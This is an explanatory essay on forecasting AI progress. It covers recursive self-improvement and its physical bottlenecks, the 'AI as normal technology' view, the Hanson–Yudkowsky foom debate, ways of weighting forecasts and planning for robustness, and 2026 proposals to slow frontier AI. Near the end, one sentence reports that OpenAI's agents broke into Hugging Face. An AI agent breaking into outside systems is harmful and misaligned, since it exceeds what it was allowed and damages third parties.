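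The most likely bottlenecks are physical. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and by one estimate 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. More computing power requires more chips, electricity and buildings. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such limits "structural, not incidental", because developing models faster doesn't remove them. An AI might find algorithms that need fewer experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues' model can't show whether it will.

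### AI as "normal technology"

Even if AI progress did explode inside the laboratories, its effects might reach the rest of the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, and not a separate species that might become superintelligent.

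Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that there is a delay between a new AI ability and its effects. A company has to build a product around the ability, customers have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve it. Each step adds to the delay and gives people a chance to influence the result. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since much of what limits an AI system lies outside it.

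Their position is no longer quite so strong. In a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and the published summary gives self-improvement as one possible cause. He still titled the next part of the talk "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

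In May, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged an important exception to the slow spread of technology. A hospital needs years to reorganise around a new tool, but a criminal using AI to break into its computers doesn't have to reorganise anything. The effects of misuse can therefore come soon after AI gains new abilities, and whether they are serious depends on how quickly defenders can use the same tools.

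In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the common reading of "normal" as predictable. They think nobody can say what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if the technology stops improving today. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say hasn't happened, and few expected chatbots to flatter some users into delusions. They also cite a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo about the years up to 2026. They found its predictions about the technology eerily accurate but its predictions about society mostly directionally wrong, and Kokotajlo has agreed about the latter.

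Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, leading critics of the idea that AI is a break with the past, agree with Vinge that people can't see very far ahead. In "AI as Normal Technology", they write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They decline to describe the world beyond the next stage of AI for the same reason. Unlike Vinge, they think foresight has always been limited in this way, and that people will be able to foresee later developments as they get closer to them.

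### Surprises on a smooth curve

Smooth progress can have sudden effects when usefulness depends on a threshold. Suppose an AI agent must get 100 steps right in a row to finish a job. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes the job less than once in 150 attempts. At 99% it finishes more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. A small, steady improvement in reliability per step would therefore turn a nearly useless tool into a dependable one.

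A forecaster with the reliability chart could have predicted that change, but it is harder to predict what people will do next. Cars improved gradually for decades, yet nobody could have predicted suburbs, supermarkets or drive-in cinemas from a chart of engine power. Likewise, nobody could have predicted the spread of AI companions just from chatbots' steady improvement at conversation.

Smooth curves can also surprise people by bending downwards. The world's population never jumped or crashed after 1960, and AI Impacts' test would find no discontinuity anywhere in the record. Yet a growth pattern that had lasted for two thousand years ended within von Foerster's lifetime. The governments of China and South Korea, which both campaigned for smaller families in the late twentieth century, now pay citizens to have children.

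## How should people forecast and plan if the past may be a poor guide?

In 1960, someone forecasting the world's population could extend a curve that had fitted the previous two thousand years, or ask why populations grew and whether the cause would last. Forecasters face the same choice about AI. They can expect it to take decades to change the economy, as most new technologies have, or reason from a mechanism that may make it different, such as software that improves itself.

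A forecaster taking the outside view looks up how similar past cases turned out and ignores the details of the present one, while a forecaster taking the inside view works from those details. Experiments on everyday plans favour the outside view, and Yudkowsky describes two in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people who planned exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

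### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 over whether this lesson applies to AI, in blog posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it suddenly outstrips everyone.

Hanson applied the outside view to his periods of ever faster growth, this time including the arrival of animal brains, and concluded that the next speed-up would be substantially overdue within a century. So the outside view can predict a break from recent trends.

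Yudkowsky answered that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a Moon rocket before anyone has flown one, because they know how each part behaves. A student predicting when she will finish an essay should look at when she finished the last few. But Yudkowsky thought that past cases mislead when the underlying causes change. He thought forecasters could then, at best, reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions about direction, without dates or growth rates. He called this the weak inside view.

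His example was Moore's law. Human engineers produced that trend, so nobody should assume it will continue unchanged once minds a million times faster do the engineering. In a comment under his post *The Weak Inside View*, he noted that ten years would give such minds ten million years of thinking time, yet someone who extended the old graph would expect chips only a hundred times faster. Progress would surely speed up, as he argued, but the fast minds would still have to wait for factories to make each chip, so we can't tell from his argument by how much.

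Hanson's best counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that his team could use to build better ones, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing and linked documents like those on the web. He understood the idea earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's process of using tools to build better tools wasn't recursive enough, and it is true that his tools only helped people invent.

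The choice of reference class decides the forecast, as it did when Platt objected to Vinge. Yudkowsky called this problem "reference class tennis". Hanson put AI in a class with farming and industry. Yudkowsky would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would make anyone who expects things to go on much as before look absurdly cautious. A LessWrong user had put it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson replied in the comments that the two views lie on a continuum, and that the important question is how well people have tested the concepts behind a forecast on other cases.

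They also disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky would put it above 10%. Neither man's predictions have fitted well so far. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an intelligent machine by hand, but today's leading companies trained their models on huge amounts of text. AI has arrived sooner than Hanson expected, and it has improved more gradually than Yudkowsky expected and at several competing companies.

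### Weighting the two models

When Yudkowsky asked, Hanson put the chance that his series of growth periods would not continue at between a quarter and a half. A forecaster can make this kind of doubt explicit by giving each model a weight.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance if current trends continue and an 80% chance if they break, and she thinks a break is 20% likely. Then

chance of the event = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%

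Now suppose a company reports that AI has doubled the pace of its research. She puts the chance of such a report at 60% if there is a break and 15% otherwise, so it is four times as likely under a break. Multiplying her earlier odds of 1 to 4 by four gives even odds. Her probability of a break rises from 20% to 50%, and her forecast rises to 45%.

The forecast changes less than the probability given to a break. If one person puts that probability at 10% and another at 30%, their forecasts would be 17% and 31%, a difference too small to matter for many decisions. Sandberg saw a danger that the thesis ends inquiry. Weighting avoids this because the forecaster has to say what would follow from a break.

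Forecasters can set the starting weight for a model that predicts a break from past trends by counting earlier breaks, and AI Impacts' count suggests a low weight for any single decade. Someone who finds the self-improvement argument convincing can start higher. After that, each model's weight should depend on how accurate its probabilities were for results that were not yet known.

The most common mistake is counting the same evidence more than once. If three benchmark records each seem four times as likely under a break as without one, multiplying the odds by four three times raises a 20% weight on a break to 94%. But if one better model set all three records, they are nearly one piece of evidence, and the weight should be close to 50%. A starting weight of zero causes the opposite error, because no evidence can raise it.

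Some evidence does not distinguish between the models. For decades, the failure of von Foerster's curve did not show in population totals, though it would have shown in birth rates.

The true model may also be missing from the list. Forecasters who split all their probability between hand-coded AI and copied brains would have missed today's language models, so it is wise to reserve some for "neither".

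Averages can mislead planners too. Suppose a region will need 100 megawatts of new power if trends continue and 1,000 if they break. If a break has a 20% chance, the average is 280 megawatts, which is nearly three times what the region needs if trends continue and less than a third of what it needs if they break. The average is useful for betting, but a planner has to consider the two futures separately.

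### Planning with a short prediction horizon

A short prediction horizon is a problem when a decision takes longer to carry out than the forecast stays accurate. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's path five days ahead and issues a new forecast every six hours. In recent years its forecasts have been off by roughly 30 nautical miles one day ahead and 200 five days ahead. Officials can often wait to order an evacuation until two or three days before landfall, when they know much better which towns are in danger.

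Forecasters can treat technology in the same way. A firm that can't say whether AI will replace its accountants by 2040 can measure every quarter what share of its tax returns AI completes without an error. In forecasting tournaments, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that people who updated their forecasts often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. But frequent updates are little help to someone who must decide today whether to build a power station that will take ten years to finish.

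For slow decisions, planners can prepare for several scenarios. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell described futures in which oil-producing countries raised prices sharply, while much of the industry expected little change. When prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond and reacted faster than many rivals. This account comes largely from people who worked on the scenarios, and companies whose scenarios were useless rarely write about them. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman found when they asked professional forecasters about an invasion of Poland.

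Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out a more systematic method, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They run it through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, change it and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them.

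Planners can compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any available plan could achieve in the same future. The table gives hypothetical profits, in millions of dollars, for a power company that doesn't know how much electricity data centres will need.

| Plan | Demand stays flat | Demand follows its trend | Demand surges | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
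| Build a large plant | −300 | 200 | 900 | 300 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Build a small plant with room to expand | −80 | 150 | 700 | 200 |

The small plant is not the best choice in any of the three futures, but it is never far behind. If the company instead chose the highest average profit, the answer would depend on the probabilities it assigned to the futures. With probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the large plant has the higher average, 260 to 246. With 50%, 30% and 20%, the small plant does, 145 to 90. Using regret avoids disputes over the probabilities, but it introduces one over which futures belong in the table.

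David Groves and Lempert used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's long-term plan became very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. They then tested a version that expanded groundwater storage and recycling early, and added further measures only if monitoring showed a shortage coming. This version eliminated more than 80% of the costly outcomes. The method worked because the analysts had a good model of the region's water. Nobody has a comparable model of an economy run partly by superintelligent machines, so robust decision making is more useful for the speed version's problems than for Vinge's.

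The water plan included a commitment to act once a measurement crossed a threshold, and AI companies make similar commitments. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

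### What people can prepare in advance

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, leaving people little time to make important decisions. They point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed.

They reject the idea that people need only make superintelligence safe and can then leave every other problem to it. Some work can wait, since a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today will add little if AI soon searches much faster. But other problems could arise before a superintelligence exists to help, such as a small group using less capable AI to take over a country. Treaties and training also take years. The last major treaty on outer space has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years, so rules that governments agree on in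 the next few years may still apply when they matter most.

Not knowing the future can make agreement easier. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them, which would give both a reason to agree now to share. Once one has clearly won, it would no longer have that reason.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people will get used to each small advance and never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as AI doing 50% of machine learning researchers' work. Such a trigger is hard to define. By Anthropic's figures, the company has passed this one if the measure is Claude's share of merged code, but is only about halfway there if the measure is the share of research and development that Claude "leads".

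They say much of this preparation would waste little if the explosion never comes. That is true of letting civil servants use the best AI models, but negotiating international treaties takes a lot of diplomats' time. They also accept that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the challenges of the next century, so they favour measures that improve decision-making in general or seem good across many possible futures. This is close to Lempert's approach.

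### Slowing development to gain time

People could also slow the change itself. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reported in June that the company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced systems. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for this (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a way to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown.

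In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. The global talks could include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

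Slower progress would lengthen the prediction horizon. People could foresee about twice as many years ahead if everything moved at half the speed. If Vinge is right, slowing down would only postpone the arrival of minds that people can't understand. But it would still give developers more time to learn to tell what a model is trying to achieve.

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Amodei's evaluators partly address this, since a company is more likely to keep to a limit if it can check that its rivals are doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

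Governments are harder to persuade. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's own conditions make an agreement with China less likely. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter limits on the advanced chips China can buy and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

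Other critics suspect that Amodei's proposal is marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some think that pacing is too weak and that companies should stop building the technology. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticized the 2023 proposal for focusing on hypothetical threats and ignoring the harm people were already doing with AI. Amodei can answer this objection more easily than the 2023 signatories could, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, but his essay is still mostly about what more capable systems might do.

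Outlook India reports that Elon Musk backed Amodei but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would give society more time before people could use or misuse them, but it would make forecasting harder. Epoch's public index leaves out unreleased models, so its scores could rise more slowly while the most capable systems kept improving at the old rate.
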